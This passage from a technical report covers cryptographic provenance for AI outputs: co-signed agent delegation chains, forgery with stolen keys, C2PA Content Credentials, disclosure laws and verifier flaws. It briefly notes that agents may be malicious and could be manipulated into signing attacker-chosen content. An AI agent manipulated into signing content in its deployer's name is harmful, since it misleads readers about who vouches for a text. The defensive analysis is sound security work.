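5. It rejects a nonce it has seen before.

The prototype cannot check everything the scope label implies. The records have no sequence numbers, so if a runtime signed a streamed reply in pieces, someone could reorder the pieces without detection. A publisher using this design should sign the complete reply.

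The evidence also depends on several assumptions:

| Component | Assumption | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent | None; they may be malicious | The runtime records harmful output |
| Deployer runtime | It signs exactly what it releases | The record may not match the real output |
| Signing key | Only the deployer can use it | A thief can sign in the deployer's name |
| List of accepted keys | It contains only approved deployers | An attacker can enrol as a deployer |
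| Verifier | It performs every check | It may accept invalid evidence |
| Network | None; it may alter data | Hashes and signatures reveal the change |

The prototype uses neither DIDs nor W3C credentials. A publisher could put the same fields in a credential and look up the deployer's key through its DID. The verifier would still need its own list of accepted deployers.

### Three ways to record a delegation

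Separate signatures on each record can't show that a chain is complete. If research.example had passed part of the work to a translation agent, someone could remove the middle record and present the other two as a direct delegation. Both remaining signatures would still verify. Liu and Yu compare three ways to connect the records.

In a *signed linked list*, each child record contains a hash of its parent's record:

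```
prev_hash = SHA-256(canonical parent record)
```

The child's deployer signs this hash with the rest of the record. Removing or changing the parent then breaks the link.

The *Merkle variant* combines the hashes of all the records so far into one value, called a Merkle root, using the same kind of tree that lets one timestamp cover many replies. This allows a short proof that one agent was in a long chain, but a verifier that checks the whole chain gains little from it. The child's deployer is still the only one who signs the new link.

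A *co-signed graph* requires both deployers to sign any link between organisations. Liu and Yu call it a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of records joined by one-way links that never form a loop. Both deployers sign the same data:

```
link data  = label ‖ SHA-256(parent record) ‖ child record
link proof = Sign(parent key, link data), Sign(child key, link data)
```

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. The child record includes the output's hash and nonce, but its list of signatures is empty because the signatures don't exist yet. The child's deployer then signs the completed record.

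All three designs also include the signed depth, which reveals when someone has cut records off the chain.

### What a thief can do with the child's key

Suppose a thief steals research.example's key and wants to blame news.example for commissioning a false summary. With a linked list, the thief can do this:

1. Copy any record that news.example has signed. These records aren't secret.
2. Write the false summary and hash it.
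3. Create a research.example record for the summary, naming the copied record as its parent.
4. Hash the copied record and enter the result as prev_hash.
5. Sign the new record with the stolen key.

The verifier finds a valid signature from research.example, a correct parent hash and the right depth, so it accepts the claim. With the Merkle variant, the thief calculates a new root in step 4 instead, and the verifier still accepts the claim. News.example never signed the link, and neither design requires it to.

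With the co-signed graph, the thief can produce research.example's signature on the link but not news.example's. Copying an old signature from news.example doesn't help, because it covers a different output hash and nonce. Liu and Yu prove that forging such a link would require breaking the signature scheme or the hash function, as long as the parent's key is safe and the parent hasn't signed that link.

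The parent, news.example, must check each co-signing request against the tasks its own agents delegated. If its signing service approved every request that carried research.example's signature, the thief could get a co-signature by asking for one. The service also has to be online, because the delegation fails if it rejects the request or doesn't answer in time.

The table shows whether a verifier accepts various forgeries.

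| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Invent a parent at another organisation | Accepts | Rejects |
| Parent's | Replace the parent record after a child has referred to it | Rejects | Rejects |
| One deployer's | Rewrite a run of that deployer's own records | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both parent's and child's | Invent a link between them | Accepts | Accepts |

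A thief who steals both keys can produce both signatures, and so can the two organisations if they conspire. Co-signing also doesn't stop someone with only the child's key from releasing a false summary in research.example's name that claims no parent.

Two other 2026 designs place the signatures differently. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent signs the task it sends to the next one, together with a hash of the previous message. Someone who steals the child agent's key can't write a new task in the parent's name. But the parent signs before the answer exists, so its signature can't cover the output as a co-signature does. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) records a person's authorisation and every later delegation in one token. Version 0.1 signs every delegation with the issuer's key, so the signatures don't show that each agent's deployer agreed. The paper's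 analysis excludes theft of that key.

### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in each of three conditions on a laptop. In every task, a parent agent called a child agent, which fetched evidence from a tool and wrote a text with a local Llama 3.1 model. Separate programs stood in for the organisations. All 30 co-signed tasks passed every check.

| | No evidence | Linked list | Co-signed graph |
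|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mean time for the whole task | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | 813.1 ms |
| Evidence | 0 bytes | 1,868 bytes | 2,096 bytes |
| Deliberate forgery with only the child's key | Nothing to check | Accepted | Rejected |

The co-signed tasks took 42.3 ms (5.5%) longer than those without evidence. This is a rough estimate of the time the evidence adds, since the linked-list tasks took even longer despite needing fewer signatures. Variation in the model's writing time, which averaged 681.3 ms in the co-signed tasks, may explain the difference. The direct measurements are more useful. Creating the child's record took 11.6 ms, and checking all the evidence took 16.7 ms.

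Liu and Yu also ran the co-signed design on three Amazon cloud hosts, and all 1,000 valid paths passed verification. Creating the evidence took 3.651 ms on average and checking it took 5.015 ms, excluding the model, encrypted connections and any cloud key service. The software rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and it issued nothing when the parent refused to sign.

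In a separate test, Liu and Yu generated 27,000 invalid chains, for example by removing a middle record or moving a record to another chain. The software accepted none of them. This tests the code rather than the cryptography, because an accepted chain would most likely have meant that the code was missing a check. Liu and Yu also chose the changes from a fixed list of attack types, so the result is only weak evidence that the software would reject attacks they didn't think of.

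### Giving agents their own DIDs

A runtime can sign for all of an organisation's agents under one DID. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, instead give each agent its own DID on the Ethereum blockchain, with two key pairs. The controller uses an administrative key to change the DID document, and the agent signs with an operational key. Issuers provide credentials about the agent's origin, tools and test scores, and check which model it uses with a watermark. When two agents meet, one checks the other like this:

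1. It sends a random number.
2. The other agent signs its credentials together with that number, which prevents it from replaying an old response.
3. The first agent looks up the DID and checks the signature, the number and the credentials.
4. It sets a small task, such as summarising a text and calculating its hash, to test whether the other agent's tools are working.
5. If the agents share an earlier conversation, both hash it. The other agent signs its hash, and the first agent compares the two.

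This identifies an agent before the work begins but doesn't sign each of its later outputs. The conversation hash comes closest to doing that, but it is meant to detect lost context. The DID document allows the operational key to sign claims, so an agent could use that key to sign outputs. An attacker might then persuade the agent to sign something else, as in Sambrook and Sovio's tests.

Registering one DID took 15.37 seconds on a test network and would have cost about $0.88 on the main one. That seems hard to justify for an agent that exists for a few minutes. An organisation could instead give each agent an instance identifier in its signed records, as Liu and Yu do, and keep a single DID for itself.

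*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent's DID with a hash of its model, measurements of its behaviour and a time-limited delegation from a human owner. The delegation is useful because it leads to someone who can take responsibility for the agent. Like AgentDID's credentials, the combination describes the agent's identity and authority, but it does not replace a signature on a particular text.

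Prakash avoids DIDs, arguing that most DID methods depend on blockchains and that verifiers still need an outside reason to trust a DID. The second objection is sound, but the first doesn't apply to did:web or did:key, which work much like AIP's own identifiers, aip:web and aip:key. Besides covering permissions, AIP lets an agent add a signed hash of its result. Prakash calls this "self-reported" by default, since the agent signs its own work, but the delegating agent or an outside reviewer can check the result and add a signature.

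The measured costs vary widely, partly because the tests cover different work on different machines:

| Design | What the test measured | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yu, co-signed | Creating the evidence, then checking it, on cloud hosts | 3.651 ms, then 5.015 ms | 2,096 bytes in the laptop test |
| Figuera | Creating a receipt, then checking it | 0.45 ms, then 0.28 ms | 467 bytes |
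| Prakash | Creating, delegating and checking a token | 2.35 ms in total | 340–380 bytes per delegation |
| Xu and colleagues | Authenticating an agent (steps 1–3) | About 6.5 seconds | 1.23 KB per credential |

AgentDID's procedure takes about 13.5 seconds. Authentication takes nearly half of that, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The small task in step 4 takes about as long as authentication, mainly because of the wait for a language model to respond. In the other designs, signing takes little time compared with generating the text. The evidence will take up more space when deployers replace Ed25519, which is used in the designs by Liu and Yu, by Figuera, and by Prakash. A single ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, more than all the evidence in Liu and Yu's co-signed test.

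Organisations that want to co-sign today have to agree on a format themselves. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard in April 2026 for verifying a chain of several delegations. The FIDO Alliance has a working group on delegating actions to agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), still an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a common way to audit delegations. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July, according to its record for *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

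## Keeping the proof attached to the content

A proof helps readers only if it reaches them, and AI-generated content rarely stays where its publisher put it. When someone pastes a paragraph into an email, takes a screenshot or uploads a picture to Instagram, the new copy often has no proof. Readers can't conclude anything from a missing proof, because genuine copies often lose theirs and a forger can leave one out.

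### What survives copying

A publisher can keep the proof and the content together in four main ways:

- *Put the content inside the credential*, as Egami and Hamasaki do with generated text.
- *Publish a credential beside the file.* The credential contains the file's hash, and readers download it separately.
- *Store a signed record inside the file.* Content Credentials, the industry standard for media files, normally work this way.
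- *Let readers look up the record.* The publisher keeps it in a database, and the reader's software finds it using a hash of the content or an identifier in a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content itself.

The table shows what happens to the proof when someone makes a new copy.

| | Paste the text elsewhere | Take a screenshot | Re-encode the file | Upload to a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
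| Content inside the credential | Lost | Lost | Survives changes to the JSON layout | Usually lost |
| Credential beside the file | Lost | Lost | Hash no longer matches | Usually lost |
| Record inside the file | Lost | Lost | Usually lost | Often lost |
| Lookup by exact hash | Works if every character is the same | Fails | Fails | Fails if the platform changes the file |
| Lookup by watermark | May work until someone rewrites the text | May work | May work | May work |

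Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A watermark holds much less information but is harder to remove by accident. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends using both, so that the watermark can still be used to find the full signed record after the file has lost its copy.

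A watermark leads to a record of the original file, so a compressed copy won't match the hash in that record. Someone could also replace a face in a picture without destroying the watermark, and the lookup would then return a genuine record of the unedited picture. The reader's software should therefore display the original next to the copy so the reader can compare them. The publisher also has to keep the database of records online for as long as it wants people to be able to check copies.

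### What platforms do with uploaded files

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the outputs of ten popular AI generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard signals showing that AI had made them, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. The platforms also commonly removed the signals afterwards.

An earlier 2026 test by Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found lower rates. YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different generators and platforms, so the difference doesn't show how much the platforms improved.

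These figures measure labelling, not how often the proof survived. A platform can read the signed record, add its own "AI" label and then delete the record. The reader has to rely on the platform's label and can't check who signed the original. So 61% is probably too optimistic for a publisher who wants readers to be able to verify its signature.

Platforms also receive a lot of content that may never have had a signal. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts look for deepfakes among posts on sensitive subjects, and the platform had labelled only 33% of those they identified. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

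### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the Content Credentials standard. The record attached to a file is called a manifest, and software creates one roughly as follows:

1. It hashes the file, leaving out the bytes where the manifest will go, since a file can't contain its own hash. It stores the result in the manifest as a statement called the hard binding.
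2. It adds other statements, for example that a model created the picture on 1 December. C2PA calls all these statements assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a document called the claim, which also names the software.
4. It signs the claim with a private key whose public half is in an X.509 certificate.
5. It embeds the manifest in the file, or saves it separately as a "sidecar" file.

If someone later edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. Readers can then see the file's history as well as its latest version.

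The bytes left out in step 1 are a weak point. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA guarantees detection only of changes outside those bytes. If they include ordinary metadata, someone could change a caption or date and the file would still pass. The paper also criticises some of C2PA's supporters for overstating what the technology can do.

The main label for AI content is a field called digitalSourceType. The value trainedAlgorithmicMedia means a model generated the whole file, and compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia means someone used a model to alter or enhance existing material. Another value covers human edits. An assertion can apply to part of a file, such as paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF or 15 seconds of a video.

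C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide published on 30 July, explains how to add more detail with the new AI-disclosure assertion. For a PDF that a publisher generated with gpt-oss-20b, it might look like this:

```json
"c2pa.ai-disclosure": {
  "modelType": "c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers",
  "modelName": "gpt-oss-20b",
  "contentProfile": {
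    "humanOversightLevel": "prompt_guided"
  }
}
```

Only modelType is mandatory, so a manifest can follow the standard without naming the model. The publisher can record the prompt and settings separately, as inputs to the generation, although recording the prompt raises the same privacy problems as it does in a W3C credential.

Developers should check the guide's examples before copying them. One example uses trainedAlgorithmicMedia for an existing picture that AI only enhanced, although the guide's definitions reserve that value for files a model created entirely.

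### Content Credentials compared with W3C credentials

A Content Credentials signature normally identifies a tool, not a publisher. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the signer has typically been an application, service or device since version 2.0 of the standard. If an editor at news.example generates a picture with Adobe's software, the signature shows which software created the manifest but may not mention news.example.

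C2PA also has more central control. It publishes a trust list of certificate authorities that validators should accept, and another of products that meet its rules. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) reports that certificates issued since July 2025 work only for Content Credentials, and that only compliant products can get them. In November 2025 companies could still vouch for their own compliance, though C2PA planned to introduce independent assessments in 2026.

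| | Content Credentials | W3C credential with a DID |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the signature identify? | Usually a tool or service | The controller of the DID |
| Who decides which signers to accept? | C2PA, through its trust list | Each verifier |
| Which files can contain the proof? | Images, video, audio, PDFs, fonts and some others | None in a standard way, but a credential can contain text or a file's hash |
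| Who uses it for AI content? | Major software companies and image generators | Mainly research projects |

Like any default list of issuers, the trust list keeps out forgers but can also exclude legitimate signers. A small publisher with its own signing program may find it hard to get a certificate. It could sign with a DID instead, but few readers have software that looks for DID signatures.

Content Credentials are much more widely adopted. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in 2023, and Decentralized Identity Foundation members have since described support in Google's Pixel 10 phone and on LinkedIn. In October 2026 the UK government began a trial on some of its own digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes the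 trial as a way for journalists and the public to check that the content is genuine. None of this shows how many readers check a record.

For pictures and video, a publisher should start with Content Credentials. A W3C credential is better for text that other software will process, because the text and the publisher's identifier can go in the same signed document.

### Adding the publisher's name

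A publisher can combine the two systems using an identity assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which is part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation. C2PA recommends CAWG's specifications for naming people and organisations. The identity assertion goes inside the manifest but has its own signature:

1. The software creates the hard binding, which contains the file's hash.
2. It prepares a short document that includes a hash of the hard binding.
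3. The publisher, or an intermediary acting for the creator, signs that document.
4. The software adds the result to the manifest and signs the claim as usual.

Nobody can move the publisher's name to a different picture, because the hash in step 2 would no longer match. The software signs the record of how the file was made, and the named person or organisation vouches for their part in it.

CAWG has defined two kinds of identity assertion. An organisation such as a newspaper can sign with an X.509 certificate. An individual can use an identity claims aggregator, an intermediary that checks, for example, that the person controls a website or an Instagram account, or has shown a government identity document. The aggregator then issues a W3C verifiable credential for that particular file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* gives an example in which the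 issuer is did:web:connected-identities.identity.adobe.com, so the DID belongs to Adobe and the creator doesn't need one.

As of December 2026, this still seems to be the only W3C credential that the identity assertion accepts. Perry and Scouten listed wider support as a proposed goal for version 1.3. CAWG has since approved that version, but the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) describes the changes as mainly removing some unused fields and adding new status codes for certificates. CAWG's chairs met W3C's credentials group on 18 August to discuss wider use of W3C credentials, and a CAWG task force is working on the subject. For now, news.example can't insert a credential signed with its own DID and expect other software to recognise it.

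Developers also have to decide which aggregators their software accepts. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* describes a software library that accepts none by default, since anyone can create a DID, so a developer has to list the exact DID of each accepted aggregator. If an aggregator isn't on the list, the library reports this but doesn't mark the whole manifest as invalid. An app that checks only the overall result could show a false name next to a genuine signature from the software. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #65* (2026) reported in September that some C2PA validators weren't checking CAWG identities properly.

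Until support improves, a publisher that wants both systems can sign the picture with Content Credentials, using an X.509 identity assertion, and then publish a W3C credential containing the hash of the finished file. The signing has to come first because embedding the manifest changes the file. This gives readers a second way to identify the publisher, but the proof is no more likely to survive an upload. If a platform removes the manifest, the file no longer matches the hash in the W3C credential.

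CAWG members have also discussed creating a separate key pair or DID for every file, which they call an identity hook. The creator could publish a picture anonymously and later prove they made it, without revealing what else they had made. This was still a proposal in November 2025.

### Plain text

Text is the hardest content to keep a proof attached to, because copying it usually transfers only the characters. In 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab noted that the leading open-source tool for Content Credentials had no built-in way to handle text. The Lab suggested putting chatbot replies in PDFs, or having AI companies contribute hashes of their outputs to a shared database. C2PA now supports PDFs, but people still copy text out of them. A shared database would need to match similar texts as well as identical ones.

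Microsoft 365 shows how a large company deals with this. In documentation updated on 1 December, Microsoft (2026) describes three marks for AI-generated text:

- *Content Credentials* are signed records in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, created and no user has changed.
- *The Office provenance marker* is an identifier inside the file. Office adds it when someone creates or edits a document with AI features.
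- *The text watermark* is a hidden pattern that the AI model adds as it writes, both in chat replies and in documents.

Suppose someone asks Copilot for a report, edits it with colleagues and pastes two paragraphs into an email. The signed record may disappear at the first edit, because the current C2PA standard doesn't support Office's editing and co-authoring. The provenance marker stays in the document, so the pasted paragraphs keep only the watermark, which rewriting can remove.

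| | Signed? | After editing in Office | In the pasted paragraphs | What can a reader learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Yes | May be lost | Lost | Which software signed the file, and that AI generated it |
| Office provenance marker | Microsoft mentions no signature | Stays | Lost | That someone used an AI-enabled Office product on the file |
| Text watermark | Microsoft mentions no signature | Stays unless someone rewrites the text | Stays | That an AI model probably generated the text |

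The only mark that Microsoft describes as signed is therefore the easiest to lose, and the most durable one doesn't identify the publisher. Checking the watermark also requires a detection tool from the company that made the model. The Office marker is especially easy to misread because it may be present even if AI wrote none of the text. Microsoft says the marks don't record who wrote each part or who is responsible for publishing it.

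The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* proposes a simpler method for web pages. An author could mark a single element, such as a summary beside a human-written article, as AI-generated. The label is only an unsigned declaration by the author, and browsers don't have to support it.

A visible link is probably the most practical addition for a publisher. Each article could include a short address where readers can find the signed text and compare it with their copy. The link appears in a screenshot and may survive copying. Forgers can add links too, so readers have to check that the address belongs to the publisher. The method works less well for a sentence quoted from a chatbot, since most people will leave out the link.

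### What the EU and California require

Laws on AI content deal mostly with whether people can recognise it as AI-generated. They may not require publishers to sign it, and a signature may not be enough to comply.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | California, SB 942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | Companies that provide generative AI systems | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest | Providers of public systems with over a million monthly users |
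| What content? | Audio, images, video and text | Deepfakes and public-interest text | Audio, images and video |
| What must they do? | Add a machine-readable mark | Tell people that AI generated or altered the content | Add a hidden mark, offer a visible label and provide a free detection tool |
| When does it apply? | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
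| Does it require a digital signature? | No | No | No |
| Does it require a named author? | No | No | No, but the hidden mark must name the provider where feasible |

The later EU date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), explains that the amendments gave systems on the market before 2 August four extra months to comply with Article 50(2). That period has now ended. Content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, although Cobalt reports that the Commission recommends adding one where possible.

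If news.example uses another company's model to write articles, the model's provider normally has to add the machine-readable mark. News.example has to tell readers when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects that review to involve people who know the subject, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. A credential signed by the responsible editor could be useful evidence of who approved the article, but the exception doesn't require one.

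The EU's code of practice gives companies more detailed guidance on marking and labelling. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code's interoperability requirements for marking systems don't exist yet, except those for digitally signed metadata. This makes signed metadata a sensible choice, but Article 50(2) also requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. A credential on a separate web page probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because it doesn't stay with the content.

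A later law, AB 853, moved the start date of SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Where feasible, the hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A provider that doesn't comply can face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't cover text, so a text-only chatbot doesn't need a mark, although it would need one in the EU.

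AB 853 also covers large online platforms from 1 January 2027. They must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and make it available to users. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly remove such data or its digital signatures. If platforms comply, many more Content Credentials should survive uploading. The rule probably won't help with a W3C credential that a publisher stores separately from the file, because the platform never receives it.

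Adding a name can also put people at risk. C2PA alone can leave the creator completely anonymous, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a filmmaker who wants to leak footage anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The standard doesn't require software to put those details in the file, but she may not know whether hers does. Publishers should therefore check what their tools record, and let contributors remove their names before the software signs the file.

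## Checking a signed output

A signature on an AI output is useful only if someone checks it. Besides verifying the signature, the reader's software has to confirm that the key belongs to the named issuer, that the credential is still in force, and that the signed text matches the text on the screen. Several published security flaws came from programs that skipped one of these checks.

### The procedure

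Suppose a browser extension finds an article on a web page, with a credential from did:web:news.example that has an embedded proof. It should check the article as follows:

1. *Read the credential.* The software finds the issuer, the cryptosuite and the address of the key. It stops if there is no proof, or if the credential uses a cryptosuite or context file it doesn't know. It shouldn't display anything from the credential yet, because an attacker could have written all of it.
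2. *Resolve the issuer's DID.* The software gets the DID document and confirms that its id is exactly the DID it asked for. The public key has to come from this document, because a forger could put any key in the credential.
3. *Check the key.* The part of the key's address before the # must be the issuer's DID. The DID document must list the key under assertionMethod, and the proof must give the same purpose. Otherwise anyone with a DID could sign in news.example's name.
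4. *Rebuild the signed data.* The software sets the signature value aside, canonicalises the proof options and the credential, hashes each one and joins the two hashes. It has to calculate the hashes itself, since a forger could supply false ones.
5. *Check the signature.* The software runs the signature check on the joined hashes with the public key from step 3.
6. *Check the dates and status.* The credential must have started and not expired, and the publisher must not have revoked it. This comes after the signature check because until then an attacker could have chosen the dates and the address of the status list.
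7. *Compare the content.* The software compares the signed text, or the signed hash of a file, with what the page displays. The first six steps look only at the credential.

With an enveloping proof, step 4 needs no canonicalisation.

Sporny and colleagues allow software to check the proof and the credential's format in either order, as long as it returns errors for the same invalid inputs. They describe their verification algorithm as the "bare minimum". Their definition of verification requires a credential to be current, but the algorithm's numbered steps don't include checks of dates or status, so a developer who implemented only those steps could accept an expired credential.

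The table applies the seven steps to some common cases.

| What someone does | Which step catches it? |
|---|---|
| Changes one word of the signed text | Step 5: the hash is different, so the signature fails |
| Replaces the issuer's DID | Step 3: the key belongs to another DID |
| Replaces the issuer's DID and the key's address | Step 5: the old signature doesn't match the new key |
| Deletes the proof | Step 1, but the software learns only that the text is unsigned |
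| Signs with a key listed only for login | Step 3 |
| Presents an expired credential | Step 6 |
| Shows a genuine credential beside different text | Step 7 |
| Presents an old credential as new, before it expires | None |
| Signs with a stolen key that the publisher hasn't revoked | None |
| Signs the same text again with their own key and DID | None |

To log someone in, a website sends random data for the person's key to sign. In a badly designed system, a malicious website could instead send the hashes of a forged article and get a genuine signature on them. The forgery fails only if the verifier checks what the key is for.

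### Signing the same text again

Anyone can replace the signature on a published article:

1. Copy the text into a new credential.
2. Enter did:web:copycat.example as the issuer.
3. Sign the credential with copycat.example's key.

All seven steps succeed, and the result is correct, because copycat.example did sign this text. Nothing in the new credential shows that an earlier one existed. The copier can also leave out the label marking the text as AI-generated, or name a different model.

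A verifier can detect the replacement only if it already expects news.example to be the issuer, for example because the article appears under that newspaper's name. If news.example got a timestamp when it published the article, it can also show that it signed the text before the copier did.

Each proof in a credential's proof set verifies separately, so someone can remove one and the others remain valid. If a publisher adds a quantum-resistant proof alongside an Ed25519 one, an attacker who could forge Ed25519 signatures would create a credential with only the Ed25519 proof. A verifier that accepted any one valid proof would accept the forgery. The quantum-resistant proof protects readers only if their software requires it.

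### Old credentials and altered pages

A genuine article from two years ago that begins "Banks are closed today" still verifies if someone posts it this morning. The signature can't prevent this, since republishing an article is often legitimate. The publisher can set an expiry date on text that goes out of date quickly, such as a weather forecast, and the reader's software can display the signing date prominently.

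Replay is easier to stop in a live exchange, where the verifier can send a random value for the other side to sign, as AgentDID does. With W3C credentials, the holder puts the value in a presentation, which is a signed wrapper around the credential. A web page can't respond this way unless the publisher runs a service that signs a new presentation for each request.

Comparing a page with its credential is difficult because the page also contains menus, adverts and captions, and W3C's data model doesn't define how software should find the part that corresponds to the signed text. An exact comparison fails if the website has changed the style of the quotation marks, but a looser one can miss changes that matter. For example, software that ignored all punctuation would treat "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" as the same dose. Opening the signed copy in a separate panel avoids the problem.

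For a picture or video, the software should hash the bytes it has already loaded. If it downloads the file again, a dishonest server can show the reader a forged file and then send the genuine one for the check.

### Trusting a DID resolver

The extension can resolve the DID on the reader's own computer or ask a resolver that another company runs. A request to a remote resolver looks like this:

```
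GET https://resolver.example/1.0/identifiers/did:web:news.example
Accept: application/did-resolution
```

The resolver's response contains the DID document, information about the lookup and information about the document. If the resolver's operator is dishonest, or an intruder controls the resolver, the response can contain an attacker's key under news.example's id. The id matches the request, so a forged article signed with that key can pass all seven steps. An encrypted connection protects the response in transit but doesn't prevent the resolver from sending the wrong key.

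Sabadello and Zagidulin (2026), in *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3*, recommended local resolvers where possible. A resolver can sign its response, but they pointed out that the signature doesn't guarantee a correct lookup. They considered methods that need no network, such as did:key, among the strongest. A local resolver may still depend on another company, because it can forward the request to a remote one. PPC Land noted a January proposal to remove such forwarding from the specification.

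The November draft omits most of this advice. In its section on dereferencing, which W3C may still change or remove, Sabadello and Zagidulin require applications to let users choose which resolvers they trust for each DID method. Few users are likely to change that setting, so the developer's default matters more. A sensible default is to resolve did:key and did:web locally, since did:web needs only an ordinary download from the publisher's site.

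The April draft also had an option that made the lookup fail if the DID document didn't list the key for the purpose the verifier had specified. That option is not in the November draft, so developers need to confirm that their verification library checks the key's listed purpose.

The operator of a remote resolver also learns which publishers a reader is checking. In February a privacy reviewer asked the working group to clarify caching and the trust between applications and resolvers, according to minutes from W3C (2026). The November draft suggests using a resolver the application already trusts, or hiding the source of the request by sending it through an intermediary with Oblivious HTTP.

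### Saved DID documents and context files

Resolvers often save DID documents to avoid downloading them for every article. A verifier using a day-old copy will accept forgeries signed with a stolen key that the publisher removed an hour ago, and will reject genuine articles signed with a key that the publisher added an hour ago.

If software can't find a new key in its saved copy of the document, it can download the document again. A removed key is still in the saved copy, so nothing prompts a new download, and the key keeps working until the copy expires. An application can request a fresh document with the noCache option, but a resolver may refuse because attackers could use such requests to overload it. The resolver must then report an error, and the application can decide whether to accept a saved copy.

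Context files, which define a credential's field names, create a less obvious risk. Suppose a signed credential includes these fields:

```json
"generatedBy": "gpt-oss-20b",
"reviewedBy": "A. Khan"
```

The publisher's context file gives each field name a full web address. An attacker writes another context file with the two addresses exchanged, makes the credential use that file, and swaps the values:

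```json
"generatedBy": "A. Khan",
"reviewedBy": "gpt-oss-20b"
```

Under RDFC, this produces the same statements as before, because the two fields have exchanged both their addresses and their values. The signature still verifies, but software that reads the fields by name now shows that a person wrote the article and a model reviewed it. A JCS signature would fail to verify, since it covers the fields as written.

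Software prevents this attack by accepting only context files that its developers have approved. For programs that read fields by name, Sporny and colleagues advise checking that each file matches a known hash, that the files are in the expected order, and that someone who knows the subject has approved their contents. Sabadello and Zagidulin also recommend comparing hashes when a resolver downloads context files.

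### Flaws in published software

Security researchers and developers have found the following mistakes in real programs:

- *Ignoring a failed check.* ACA-Py, open-source software for building identity services, checked the proof on a presentation but left the result out of its final "verified" value. A dishonest verifier could save someone's presentation and replay it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-21669* lists the flaw as critical and gives the affected versions as 0.7.0 to 0.10.4.
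- *Not comparing the signer with the issuer.* The vp-toolkit package checked that a credential's signature was intact, but not that the signer was the issuer. Someone who had received one credential could create others that looked genuine. Wiz's *GHSA-p94w-42g3-f7h4* rates this as high severity and dates its publication to March 2020. It affected versions before 0.2.2.
- *Using a key supplied by the attacker.* A JOSE library accepted a public key from the header of the message it was checking, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. CIRCL describes the same fault in Authlib, a Python library, when the calling program supplied no key. Both entries date from March 2026. Enveloping proofs use this format, so publishers and verifiers who choose JOSE should check their library's version.
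- *Reading something other than what the signature covers.* Fedify is a library for building social networks that exchange posts. An attacker could restructure a signed JSON-LD document so that Fedify interpreted it differently and the signature still passed. Vulners' *CVE-2026-42462* lists corrected versions in five release series.

None of these attacks required breaking a hash function or signature scheme. CIRCL lists 1,267 vulnerabilities in which a program fails to verify a signature properly. This shows that the error is common, but the total covers all kinds of software, so it is weak evidence of how often credential libraries fail.

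Developers can make a test credential from each row of the table of cases and check that their software gives the expected result. Some tests should use credentials with valid signatures but the wrong issuer or purpose, because changing one word of a signed output tests only step 5.

### What conformance tests show

W3C publishes automated tests of software that uses the EdDSA cryptosuites. A run on 8 February 2026 included nine verifiers for eddsa-rdfc-2022. The tests send each verifier faulty credentials and pass if it returns an error code for rejection. Most of the failures were "not found" and "bad gateway" errors or missing responses, which suggests that some of the services were offline or had moved. These failures don't show that the verifiers would accept a forgery.

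In a more worrying failure, a verifier apparently accepted a credential it should have rejected. It returned a success code for a credential that tests how software handles relative web addresses, which JSON-LD processors can drop before hashing.

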